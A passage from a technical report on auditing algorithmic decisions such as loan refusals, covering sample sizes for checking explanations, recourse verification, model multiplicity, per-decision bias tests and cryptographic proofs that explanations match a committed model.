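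That figure indicates the scale of the problem, not an exact requirement. Suppose the auditor accepts 1 per cent imprecision, sets γ at 0.1 and wants 95 per cent confidence. With the constants from the proofs, the minimum for a locality of 3⁻¹⁹ is about 8 million cases, while the method that is sure to work needs about 2 × 10¹⁷. The hardest cases in the proof of the minimum also have regions shaped like boxes, not balls. Still, few lenders have even 8 million applicants.

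### When random cases are enough

The lower bound is a worst-case result. For any given auditor, some model and some explanations will defeat it, but most lenders could still be easy to audit. Worst-case guarantees about explanations can be far from what happens in practice. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), which is about computing explanations rather than auditing them, the theoretical guarantee requires about 10¹¹ samples on the Adult data, but about 1,000 were enough.

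Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg are mainly worried about data with many dimensions, such as images. They accept that Anchors, which looks for rules that cover as many people as possible, can give auditable explanations for tables with few features, so their statement that groups of users are "never" able to audit explanations is too strong. Their proofs also don't cover SHAP, because it specifies neither a region nor a rule.

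Locality is a pessimistic measure too, since the person with the rarest region determines it. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) instead use the size of the largest group of people in which nobody falls in anyone else's region. If a lender's explanations sort all its applicants into ten broad categories, that group has at most ten members, however rare one of the categories is. For explanations like those from Anchors, where the rule gives everyone in the region the same answer, a modest random sample is enough for an auditor if the group is small. If the explanations use many small, separate regions, the group is large, and their result supports the earlier pessimism.

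They also prove that if the largest such group has α members, at most a share 2λα of the population have regions that each hold a share λ of the population or less. With ten categories, at most 2 per cent of applicants have regions that cover 0.1 per cent of the population or less. The auditor can therefore check the explanations that nearly everyone receives. The remaining applicants may get explanations that nobody can check from random cases. Because these applicants are unusual, they may also have the best grounds for a challenge.

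### Choosing which cases to test

An auditor who can query the model can draw realistic files from the region that the lender states and count how often the model departs from the rule. This avoids waiting for real applicants who fall within the region. For Anchors, *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows that if the auditor tests n files, the probability that the estimated error is off by Δ or more is at most 2exp(−2Δ²n).

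With 185 random files from the region an explanation covers, the estimate for that explanation is within 0.1 of the truth with 95 per cent confidence. The number of files needed doesn't depend on the number of features or the size of the region. But if the region covers only 1 in 1.16 billion files, an auditor would have to draw about 215 billion files to get 185 from it.

The advantage is much smaller for broad regions. If the lender's rule about debt ratios and time in the job covers 5 per cent of applicants, an auditor can expect to find 185 such applicants among 3,700 randomly chosen past decisions. A large lender's records would be enough, if the lender had kept them and would hand them over.

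The auditor's files have to resemble the real people in a region, because the local loss is a share of those people. Bressan and colleagues prove that estimating such averages can be hard even for someone who knows the model perfectly, because the averages also depend on how common different kinds of people are. If a region is so small that its only real applicant is the one who got the explanation, the auditor has to invent the others, and the lender can object that they are unrealistic. In that case, it is also unclear what an accurate explanation would mean.

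The auditor also has to know the region of applicants that an explanation covers. A letter saying that a lower debt ratio would have been enough for approval doesn't specify that region. Explanations would be much easier to test if lenders had to state who else each one applies to and how often it is wrong about them.

### How true explanations can save an auditor work

Yadav and colleagues mainly ask what an auditor gains from true explanations. Their auditor wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a feature such as sex, meaning that changing that feature alone can change the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of files that differ only in that feature. If the feature changes the decision in at least 1 per cent of pairs, testing 299 pairs gives at least a 95 per cent chance of finding one where it does.

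For a linear model, an auditor who is given a true counterfactual can check this with a single query. The score is a weighted sum of the features, so the files exactly at the threshold form a flat surface. The shortest route to that surface is perpendicular to it and changes every feature with a non-zero weight. So if the closest counterfactual leaves sex unchanged, the model gives sex no weight.

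This only works if the counterfactual is the closest one in straight-line distance and is allowed to differ in every feature at once, including those the applicant can't change. A lender has little reason to provide that kind of counterfactual.

Anchors don't help in the worst case, because an anchor can be true and still cover only cases far from the threshold. Typical anchors did help in experiments. On the Adult data, the auditor needed fewer than half as many queries to learn the model with anchors as without them.

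For decision trees, the explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. The auditor changes an answer along the path to see another branch, and repeats this until a path includes the feature. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree. Yadav and colleagues ran the method 1,000 times on each of several trees. These are the averages for their deepest trees:

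| Data | Feature | Nodes in the tree | Queries with explanations | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | Sex | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit card defaults | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover | Wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |

All these trees used the feature, so the figures measure how quickly an auditor can find a problem. Clearing a lender is harder, because the auditor may have to explore the whole tree to conclude that it never uses the applicant's sex.

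Explanations may no longer reduce the number of queries an auditor needs if the lender might lie. Suppose the lender has to give true decisions, perhaps because the auditor already knows some of them, but could give false explanations. Checking an anchor's stated error rate to within 0.01 takes about 18,400 queries, far more than the 299 pairs needed to test for sensitivity without any explanation. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing directly when a deployer is likely to lie, much as Bordt and colleagues do. One query can confirm that a counterfactual changes the decision, but it is hard to confirm that no closer counterfactual exists.

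### True explanations that reveal little

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) show in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* how little one explanation reveals about a complex model. They start with all the models the lender might be using that would have made the same decision about the applicant, then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. They call the explanation "informative" if the remaining set is less complex than the original set, and they measure a set's complexity by how well its models can fit random labels.

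By this standard, SHAP and Anchors are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and gradients (the slopes of the score at one point) and counterfactuals are uninformative about smooth functions in general. A flexible enough model can produce a given explanation for one person and behave in almost any way on other inputs. Explanations become informative if the auditor knows that the model is simple, such as a shallow tree. Günther and colleagues also suggest that deployers could attest that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of inputs, which would give an auditor with query access a specific claim to test.

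They call explanations without such assurances meaningless, which is too strong for an individual challenge because their definition concerns knowledge of the whole model. An applicant whose true ratio is 38 per cent could still win her loan if she learned that 40 would have been enough.

An auditor may also have to look for explanation hacking, in which a deployer gives only the true explanations that suit it. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender who tells a woman that she would have got a loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest features, but withheld this one, which changes only her gender.

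They tested whether an auditor could detect this on the Adult data, with a provider that avoided counterfactuals involving sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the provider's code, model and stated criterion. When the provider claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, the first ten cases revealed the avoidance. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, none of the first ten cases revealed it, and only 8 of the first 100 did. Ties are common under that criterion, so the provider could usually find a counterfactual that left those attributes out and required no more changes.

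Detection is harder if the provider doesn't disclose the random settings it used. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other couldn't change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, so an auditor who looked only at the average quality of the explanations could easily mistake selection for chance. Hinns and colleagues also prove that an auditor who has only the explanations can't detect selection at all if there are no limits on what model, method or criterion the provider might have used.

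Even full disclosure doesn't reveal what else the provider tried, since the provider can choose its criterion after seeing the results. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard procedures that others can reproduce. An auditor with query access can also test for the missing explanation by changing only the sex on the woman's file. If the decision changes, the auditor has grounds to challenge the lender, whatever the lender's reason for omitting that explanation.

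### Which access buys which guarantee

An auditor with more access can answer more questions, but some answers remain hard to compute even with the whole model. Li (2026), in *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations*, considers a lender that learns facts one at a time. A stable income and low debt justify a loan, a recent default overturns that decision, and a guarantor restores it. The auditor wants to know whether the facts disclosed so far settle the decision, regardless of what is disclosed later.

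Li assumes that the auditor already has the model as an explicit list of rules and exceptions. The auditor can then quickly check that a set of facts settles a refusal. The same check for approvals is coNP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case exists only if P = NP, an open question. In tests on credit, income and medical data, simplified to 6 to 12 yes-or-no fields, two to four facts settled the decision and exact checks were feasible.

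| Access | What an auditor can establish | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | Whether an explanation conflicts with a person's own records | Selective explanations can go undetected |
| Random decisions with their explanations | Whether explanations that cover many people fit the model | Data needed grows roughly as one over locality |
| Queries of the auditor's choice | One explanation's error to within 0.1, from 185 files | Needs a stated region and realistic files |
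| Chosen queries with true, closest counterfactuals | Whether a linear model uses a feature, from one query | Fails if the lender restricts or falsifies the counterfactuals |
| The model and the full explanation procedure | Whether an explanation follows the stated procedure | Alternatives the deployer tried and withheld; computing time |

In the loan example, query access together with a sample of real applicants' files would be most useful to an auditor, who could learn how the model behaves from the queries and which cases are realistic from the files. The source code is less useful for checking one explanation, but the auditor would need it to find out how the lender chose that explanation from the alternatives.

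The guarantees for chosen queries depend on the lender answering with the model that made the decisions. Yadav and colleagues note that an auditor can't detect a lender that answers every query from a different model, and suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party. An auditor can partly check for a substitute by replaying past cases. If the substitute disagrees with the lender's records in at least 1 per cent of cases, replaying 299 random files will expose it with 95 per cent confidence. But a lender that recognised those files could return the recorded decisions and use the substitute for other queries. Cryptographic methods address this by making the lender commit to its model or its answers in advance, and *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) also hides from the provider which answers the auditor looks up.

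## Computer tests for decisions that cannot be changed or turn on chance

An auditor who can query the model that made the decisions can test those decisions directly, without starting from the lender's explanations. The tests look for refusals that nothing the applicant does could reverse, or that an equally good model would not have made. Researchers have written programs for both tests but have mostly run them on models they trained themselves from public data. Their percentages are therefore better evidence that such refusals can happen than of how often they happen at real lenders.

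### Listing what a person can change

A model can refuse someone for reasons she cannot change. *Prediction Without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) calls this a fixed prediction and proposes a test for it, called recourse verification. Earlier programs searched for a change that would get a person approved. When such a program found nothing, nobody could tell whether no such change existed or the search had missed it. Recourse verification has to determine which of these is true.

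The auditor first writes rules for which changes to a person's file are possible. If x is the file and a is a change, the new file is x + a. Some rules apply to a single field. A person can't choose to change her age, she can gain a degree but not lose one, and her number of accounts must be a whole number. Other rules link fields. For example, if her account history grows by two years, her age must also rise by two years. The changes that obey all the rules form the action set, A(x).

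Kothari and colleagues recommend including only rules that hold for everyone, which an auditor can work out from a description of the data. Real people face further limits. Someone who looks after a sick parent, for example, may be unable to work more hours. The test can therefore show that a model gives some people decisions they can't change, but it can't rule this out.

The next step is to list every file the person could end up with, which is her reachable set:

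R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}.

A program finds the smallest permitted change to a person's file, records the changed file, rules out that change and searches again until no permitted changes are left. The auditor then enters each recorded file into the model. If the model approves any of them, the person has recourse. If it refuses them all, her prediction is fixed, unless the list is incomplete, in which case the test is inconclusive.

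### A worked example

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants on three facts. It adds 1 point for a savings account, adds 2 for low debts or 1 for medium debts, and subtracts 3 for a past default. It approves anyone who scores at least 1. A man with a past default, medium debts and no savings account scores −2.

He can open a savings account, and his debts can go up or down, but he can't undo the default. That leaves six files in his reachable set, including his current one. The model scores them as follows:

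| | Low debts | Medium debts | High debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No savings account | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Savings account | 0 | −1 | −2 |

None reaches 1 point, so his refusal is fixed. A program that ignored the rule about defaults would have offered "no default" as a solution, because that would bring him to 1 point, even though he cannot undo a past default.

Real files have far more combinations, so Kothari and colleagues split the fields into groups that don't affect one another, list the possibilities for each group and then combine them.

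An auditor can sometimes show that an applicant has recourse without querying the model. Suppose 1,000 people in the lender's data repaid their loans, and the applicant could change her file to match any of 60 of theirs. A model that wrongly refuses less than 6 per cent of the 1,000 must approve at least one of those 60 files, so she has recourse.

### How many refusals are fixed

Kothari and colleagues trained logistic regression, XGBoost and random forest models on three public credit datasets. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, while the other two combine many decision trees. The table shows the share of refused people whose predictions could not be changed.

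| Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit lines (5,842 people) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German borrowers (1,000 people) | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268 people) | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the home-equity data, XGBoost and the random forest ranked applicants by risk about equally well. A lender could have left fewer people without recourse by choosing XGBoost, and lost almost no accuracy.

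But the share of fixed refusals can also vary between models of the same type. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024) also trained XGBoost on the home-equity data and found that 53.1 per cent of refusals were fixed, more than twice the earlier figure. The difference probably comes from how each team tuned its model. An auditor therefore has to test the model the lender uses.

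The shares also depend on the rules about what a person can change. For the home-equity data in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) treat an outside estimate of a person's credit risk and her past late payments as things she can't change. But credit scores move as people pay down their debts, and American credit reports normally drop late payments after seven years, so some of these "fixed" refusals would be better described as fixed for now.

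Kothari and colleagues used their results to check AR and DiCE, two programs that suggest changes to refused applicants. They looked for "loopholes", where the program suggests something impossible, and "blindspots", where it finds nothing although a workable change exists. For people whom XGBoost refused on the home-equity data, DiCE suggested something impossible in 42.1 per cent of cases and found nothing in another 42.7 per cent. A workable change did exist for about half of the people for whom it found nothing. Across all the tests, the share of refused people who got impossible suggestions ranged from 2.2 to 57.7 per cent.

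Simple rules are not enough to prevent this. With only the rules that some fields can't decrease and others must be whole numbers, AR reported recourse for about 99 per cent of the people whom logistic regression had refused on the home-equity data, although 22.2 per cent of them had none. A lender that put such advice in its refusal letters would be telling some people to make impossible changes.

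### Testing whole groups without personal data

Recourse verification covers only the people in the auditor's data. Lawless and colleagues instead test every possible applicant in a region, such as men aged 21 to 25. They call a region "responsive" if everyone in it has recourse and "confined" if nobody does, though many regions are neither.

The auditor needs the model's weights and a description of the region, but no personal records. The method, ReVer, works only for linear models. It searches for the largest "box" (upper and lower limits on each feature) within which nobody has recourse.

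ReVer proves that nobody in a box has recourse by writing three requirements as inequalities and showing that they contradict one another. The requirements are that the person is in the box, the change is permitted, and the model approves the result. For example, suppose people in the box can gain at most 3 points but need at least 5. If z is the gain, then z ≤ 3 and −z ≤ −5. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2, which is impossible.

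Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a proof exists whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. Formally, Az ≤ b has no solution exactly when some y ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀy = 0 and bᵀy = −1. ReVer chooses the limits of the box and the multipliers y together. The lemma requires quantities that can take fractional values, which a field like "has a savings account" cannot. Lawless and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the answer for many common rules.

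The ReVer study divided possible home-equity applicants into 155 regions by characteristics that people can't change. An audit that tested only the people in the training data, and passed a region if all of them had recourse, would have passed 91.6 per cent of the regions. ReVer showed that only 54.2 per cent were responsive. The simpler audit therefore had blindspots in 37.4 per cent of regions, meaning that it passed them although somebody in each could get a fixed refusal. Of the 715 regions in the Give Me Some Credit data, the simpler audit had blindspots in 12 per cent, and ReVer showed that 18.3 per cent were completely confined.

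Many of these blindspots may contain no real people. Lawless and colleagues checked 155 home-equity regions against applicants they had kept out of training. Only 1.9 per cent of the 155 were regions that the simpler audit had wrongly passed or would pass and that also contained an applicant with a fixed refusal. They reply that a deployed model will be used on many more people than a test set contains. That is a good reason to run the test before launch, but an auditor who finds a confined box should still check whether anyone is likely to be in it.

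Their most persuasive result concerns Pennsylvania's sentencing risk assessment, a published scoring system that uses 37 features and rates people with fewer than 5 points as low-risk. Lawless and colleagues tested whether age and sex alone could rule out a low-risk rating. They held those two features constant and let everything else vary, including the current conviction and the whole criminal record, although nobody can erase a conviction. ReVer found two groups whose age and sex ruled out a low-risk rating. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, describe one finding as a prediction that every man under 21 will reoffend, whatever his record. They add that outside reviewers had audited the score periodically without noticing this.

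A young man could use this finding to challenge the scoring system as a whole, but it wouldn't show that his own rating was wrong, since a system that ignored his age might have given him the same one.

### Reasons that a person can act on

A refused applicant usually gets reasons instead of a list of possible changes. American guidance recommends giving up to four reasons, and lenders often choose them with LIME or SHAP. Cheon and colleagues (2024) tested whether acting on those reasons would help.

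They give each feature a responsiveness score, which is the share of permitted changes to that feature that would get the person approved:

μⱼ(x) = Pr(f(x + a) = approve | a ∈ Aⱼ(x)),

where Aⱼ(x) contains the permitted changes to feature j, along with any knock-on effects. In their example, a model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve her with two loans, refuse her with one and approve her with none, so the number of loans scores 2/3. A guarantor would be enough by itself and scores 1. Age scores 0 because she can't change it.

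With logistic regression on the home-equity data, 41 per cent of refused people could have got approval by changing one feature. Another 36.8 per cent needed to change at least two together, and the rest had fixed predictions. Even perfectly chosen reasons would therefore not have helped 59 per cent of refused people if they acted on just one. LIME did much worse, with none of the four features enough on its own in 92.7 per cent of its explanations. The figure for SHAP was 77.3 per cent.

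Some of the changes that did work were strange. One applicant was using 99 per cent of her available credit, and the model would have approved her at 66 per cent but not at 55. Another, with a monthly income of 4,100, could have got a loan by earning at least 581 less. Like the case of the German borrower who would have done better by asking for more money, these results suggest a flaw in the model but don't prove that either refusal was wrong.

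Cheon and colleagues propose that lenders name only features with a positive score. They also suggest that lenders could withhold explanations from people with fixed predictions and alert the developer or a regulator instead. This may suit recourse, but it would make decisions harder to contest. The man with the default would never learn that it was why he was refused, which he would need to know to challenge the record if it was wrong. American law also entitles him to the reasons for his refusal, whether or not he can do anything about them.

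### Sampling when the list is too long

If income can take any value, an auditor cannot list every file a person could reach through permitted changes. Cheon and colleagues (2025) instead draw permitted changes at random and estimate the share that would alter the prediction. The method works for any type of model, and the auditor needs only query access.

To show that fewer than a share τ of changes would work, with at most a probability α of wrongly concluding this, the auditor needs more than log α / log(1 − τ) samples. For τ = 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence (α = 0.05), the auditor needs 299. If the model refuses all 299 samples, the auditor can treat the person as having almost no recourse.

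Failing to change a prediction in 299 random tries doesn't prove that it is fixed. If one change in 500 would work, the tries would miss it 55 per cent of the time. A lender that knew about that change could tell the applicant.

Cheon and colleagues applied the test to models that predict whether someone will be rearrested within three years of release, using data on 29,400 defendants in New York State. Their rules let people clear their past arrests and join more programmes, but not change their age or sentence. They report that 17.3 per cent of those predicted to be rearrested had fixed predictions. The share may be higher, because the 5,084 people they count are 17.3 per cent of all the defendants in the data, including those not predicted to be rearrested.

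They then relaxed one rule at a time to see which fields were responsible. Age at release and a field marking someone as a drug abuser mattered most. An auditor can use this step to identify features that a developer might remove and to see how much a result depends on a disputed rule, such as whether someone marked as a drug abuser can lose that label.

Developers can also try to prevent refusals that cannot be changed during training. In *CERBO*, Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) train tree-based models so that a requested share of refused people, such as 70 per cent, have recourse within a set limit on effort. In simulated deployments, they could guarantee the requested share in 11 of 12 settings, compared with 2 for an earlier method. The guarantee is statistical and assumes that future applicants resemble those in the sample used to check it.

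Part of the program can check existing tree models in milliseconds per person. Any change it certifies leads to approval, but a workable change may exist even when it certifies none. An auditor can therefore use it to confirm that people have recourse, but would need another method to show that a refusal cannot be changed.

### Searching for errors instead of actions

All these tests concern what a person could do next, and none shows whether the refusal was right. Suppose the default in the worked example belongs to somebody else with the same name. The man's correct score is then 1 and the lender should have approved him, so he has a winning challenge even though his prediction is fixed.

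An auditor could look for such cases by running the same search over plausible errors in the record. Kothari and colleagues don't do this, but an auditor could adapt their method easily. The rules for what the search may alter would be very different, because a file can be wrong about a default or an age even though the person can't change either. The auditor would list mistakes that are common in such files, such as a paid-off loan still listed as owed or a namesake's default, and run the classifier on the file with each one corrected.

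For the applicant whose debt-to-income ratio is wrongly recorded as 45 per cent, the search would try removing each of her loans. If removing the car loan brought the ratio to 38 per cent and the score above 0.60, the lender could ask her whether she had paid it off. She would know which entry to check first, which is what Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to achieve. If no plausible correction changed the decision, she would know she needed other grounds for a challenge, such as a new job contract.

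The search wouldn't show that the file is wrong, so she would still need her loan statements. The result would also depend on which errors the auditor allows. If the auditor lets enough fields be wrong at once, almost any refusal will turn into an approval. The results would stay useful if the auditor allowed only one or two errors at a time, of kinds that credit bureaus often have to correct.

### Measuring disagreement between equally good models

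Kothari and colleagues noticed that equally good models can leave very different people without recourse. Such models can also make different decisions about the same person. In the earlier example of predictive multiplicity, 7 of a lender's 20 models approved the applicant and 13 refused her.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose two measures that an auditor could report. A person's conflict ratio is the share of models in the minority:

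c(x) = min{n₁, n₀} / (n₁ + n₀),

where n₁ models approve her and n₀ refuse. Here it is 7/20, or 0.35, the same number as the multiplicity bound. The second measure, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ. At δ = 0, it counts everyone about whom even one model disagrees.

To assemble the models, the auditor finds the best model of the chosen type, then trains many more with different settings, random seeds and samples of the data. The auditor keeps those whose accuracy is within a tolerance ε of the best model's.

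These tests need to vary the training data. Frohnapfel and colleagues created a dataset in which half of the cases had random outcomes. Even 10,000 models trained on the same data agreed about these cases far too often. With only 200 models, each trained on a random resample of the data, the measured disagreement came close to the true level. A lender that retrained its model changing only the random seed could therefore report much less disagreement than there really is.

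The tolerance matters just as much. In their test on American census data, the best model correctly predicted whether a person had a job 77.6 per cent of the time. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, they also accepted models that were right only 67.6 per cent of the time. A lender could reasonably object that such models aren't equally good, and an auditor who used a stricter tolerance would find less conflict.

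Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act supports reporting these figures because it requires providers to document a system's accuracy for "specific persons". The full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that group figures are enough. Their argument also relies on articles that the EU has postponed to December 2027. They acknowledge that expecting deployers to check the conflict for each person goes beyond what the Act requires.

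An auditor can also test how stable a decision is when the person's file changes slightly. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines "local discrepancy", which compares the decision on the original file with the other models' predictions for slightly altered versions of it. A high value means a small error in the record could affect the decision as much as the choice of model.

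All of this takes more than query access, because someone has to train the rival models on the deployer's data or very similar data. The deployer is in the best position to do that.

### What the measurements find in Catalonia's prisons

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) measures multiplicity on real records. Prisons in Catalonia have used a risk assessment called RisCanvi since 2009, and its ratings can influence parole. Singh and Castillo obtained data on about 17,500 releases and trained new models to predict whether a person would return to prison for a new offence within five years. The models were simple points systems, with limits on how much their error rates could differ between groups.

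The study compared 78 models' predictions for 1,881 people released in 2019. Each model had come within one percentage point of the best on the training data. Two models chosen at random agreed about a random person 91 per cent of the time, but about 30 per cent of people got conflicting predictions.

Those two figures are consistent because a different decision from just one of the 78 models is enough to put someone in the 30 per cent. Within that group, two randomly chosen models disagreed about 30 per cent of the time on average, which corresponds to a split of roughly 14 models against 64. Most of these people were near the threshold.

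The models could have disagreed much more. If 78 models are each wrong about 35 per cent of people, then under Singh and Castillo's formula two of them could agree as little as 54 per cent of the time. The real models mostly made the same mistakes. This makes arbitrariness less of a concern, but it also makes agreement between models weak evidence that they are right.

The 78 models are possible replacements for RisCanvi, so the results don't show how many prisoners the existing system has rated arbitrarily. The shares may also differ for loans or job applications, where comparable measurements are harder to find. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, a 2026 paper on reconciling such models, cites earlier work that found more variation between models near the threshold and for people from minority groups.

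Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the 78 models. They compare this to a built-in appeal, because prisoners automatically get what they might otherwise have to argue for without knowing how the score works. Compared with a single points system, the policy raised accuracy from 64.6 to 71.2 per cent. It cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly predicted to reoffend from 43 to 27.8 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31.1 per cent.

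Accuracy improved partly because most people in the test group didn't reoffend, which favours any policy that predicts low risk more often. The stronger argument for such a policy is the legal principle of giving a defendant the benefit of the doubt, which a lender has no duty to do for an applicant.

### Testing hiring decisions for discrimination

Kenji, the imagined job applicant whom an employer would have hired if he had been white, needs a different test. His complaint is about a decision the employer has already made, and it doesn't depend on whether he can change anything. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) offers a method that examines one decision at a time. New York City's law on hiring tools, by contrast, requires audits that compare whole groups.

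The auditor sets a candidate's protected characteristics, and any close substitutes for them, to the values of the favoured group and keeps everything else the same. The auditor then gets a new score from the system, subtracts it from the original, and flags the decision if it changes. This takes two queries per candidate.

Barach tested the method on two logistic regression models he had trained on public data, not on a real hiring system. One used Adult, an income dataset, and treated a predicted income above $50,000 as advancing to the next stage. The other used COMPAS, a set of American criminal justice records.

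On Adult, 8 per cent of 14,653 decisions changed. Only 0.9 per cent, or about 130 people, were rejections that became acceptances. The other 7.1 per cent must have been acceptances that became rejections, which is more than half of all acceptances. This is odd, because moving people into the favoured groups should mostly raise their scores. Age may explain it. Barach counts people over 40 as disadvantaged, as employment law does, but they tend to earn more than younger people, so a model that predicts income may favour them. An auditor has to check which group a particular model favours before choosing the baseline.

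Barach reports that the size of the change in score identifies flipped decisions very well, with an AUC of 0.963, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This is little evidence that the method finds real discrimination, because Barach defines a biased decision as one that flips in this same test. The same limit applies to the finding that reviewing the 5 per cent of decisions with the largest changes would catch 55 per cent of the harmed candidates. An auditor who has run both queries already knows which rejections became acceptances and can review all of them.

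The explanations are less reliable than the flags. One rejected woman's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after the change, a difference of 38.1 points before rounding. The explanation attributes 9.83 points to her sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race, or about 21.5 in total. It is based on a simplified linear copy of the model, which leaves over 40 per cent of the difference unexplained. In a complaint, she would do better to rely on the two scores than on the explanation.

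Reversing all the flagged decisions on Adult would have raised women's acceptance rate from 8 per cent of men's to 45 per cent, still well below the 80 per cent that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. Much of the remaining gap came from education and working hours, which Barach counts as merit but which also differ between men and women in the data. A candidate whom the test doesn't flag may therefore still have a case if she can show that one of those features disadvantages women and has little to do with the job.

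## Cryptographic proofs that an explanation came from the committed model

Most of these tests rely on the lender to answer an auditor's queries with the same model that made its decisions. Cryptography can ensure that it does. The lender can also use cryptography to prove that it followed an agreed method to produce an explanation, without revealing the model.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

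A commitment fixes a choice without revealing it. Suppose Ana tells Ben she can predict Saturday's football score. On Friday she writes down her prediction, seals it in an envelope and gives it to him. Ben can't read the prediction before the match, and Ana can't change it afterwards. Cryptographers call these properties hiding and binding.

A lender can commit to a model in much the same way. It combines the model's weights, the numbers that determine its scores, with a secret random number. It runs the result through a standard function that turns any data into a short string, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly work out the weights from the string, and the lender can't feasibly find other weights that produce the same string.

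A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. He puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. Ana can always tell if the balls differ, but if they were the same she would have to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 right answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

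A lender can use the same principle to prove statements about its hidden weights, for instance that they give a particular applicant a score of 0.58. In modern systems, the lender sends a single file instead of answering rounds of questions, and the applicant's computer checks the file against the published commitment.

### How ExpProof works

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses both tools to prove that a lender calculated a LIME explanation correctly. Before anyone applies, the lender publishes a commitment to its model's weights and another to a secret random number. The model's type and size are public, and the LIME settings are either public or committed too.

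LIME fits its linear model to random variations of the applicant's file, so a lender could cheat by drawing new variations until it got an explanation it liked. To prevent this, ExpProof has the lender fix a random number before the applicant sends one of her own, and the sum of the two determines every variation. The lender can't steer the result because it can't change its number after seeing hers, and she can't because she doesn't know the lender's number.

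The lender then runs the model on her file and on the variations (300 in the main experiments). The proof covers all of these outputs so that the lender can't use the committed model for the decision but generate the explanation from another model that looks better.

Next the lender has to find the linear model that fits the outputs best. Repeating that search inside a proof would be very slow, so the lender does it outside and proves only that the answer is good enough. If LIME gives all the variations equal weight, the search looks for the coefficients w that minimise

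l(w) = (1/2n)‖Xw − y‖² + α‖w‖₁,

where X holds the n variations and y the classifier's outputs. The first term measures how badly the linear model fits. The second penalises large coefficients, which pushes many of them to zero and keeps the explanation short. A related formula gives a floor that no choice of w can get below:

g(v) = −(n/2)‖v‖² − vᵀy,

for any v such that every entry of Xᵀv is between −α and α. If l(w) − g(v) ≤ ε, the lender's answer is within ε of the best possible one. In the same way, someone can show that a 12-kilometre route is nearly the shortest without listing every route, by showing that no route is shorter than 11.9 kilometres.

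Because the tolerance ε applies only to the quality of the fit, two linear models could both pass and still rank the applicant's features differently. Whoever sets the rules should therefore keep ε small.

The applicant receives the decision, the features with the largest coefficients and the proof. She can check her own explanation without other people's letters, which an outsider relying on random cases would have to collect.

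### What the experiments measured

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on three public datasets: Adult, German Credit and a set of credit card defaults. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units, or roughly 500 to 700 weights each. Their random forests had five or six trees, compared with the training software's default of 100. They ran the proofs on a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory.

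With standard LIME, a proof for a neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 KB. The table gives average costs for the recommended version and for a variant called BorderLIME.

| | LIME, networks | BorderLIME, networks | LIME, forests | BorderLIME, forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes | 2.02 minutes | 8.46 minutes |
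| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds | 0.14 seconds | 0.44 seconds |
| Size | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB | 16.2 KB | 17.3 KB |

One server could produce proofs for 10,000 refusals in about eight days, at 1.17 minutes per proof, so the computation required is not a serious objection for models this small.

The researchers also looked for versions of LIME that need less computation to prove but explain the model equally well. LIME can draw its variations from a bell curve or evenly from a box around the file, and it can give closer variations more weight or weight them all equally. Even sampling and equal weights each reduce the computation needed for the proof. To compare the four versions, they drew 1,000 new points near each of 50 people and counted how often the linear model's prediction matched the network's. The versions did about equally well, though the bell curve had a slight advantage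 on the credit card data, which has the most features. They recommend combining the bell curve with equal weights. With only 50 people and wide error bars, the test could have missed modest differences.

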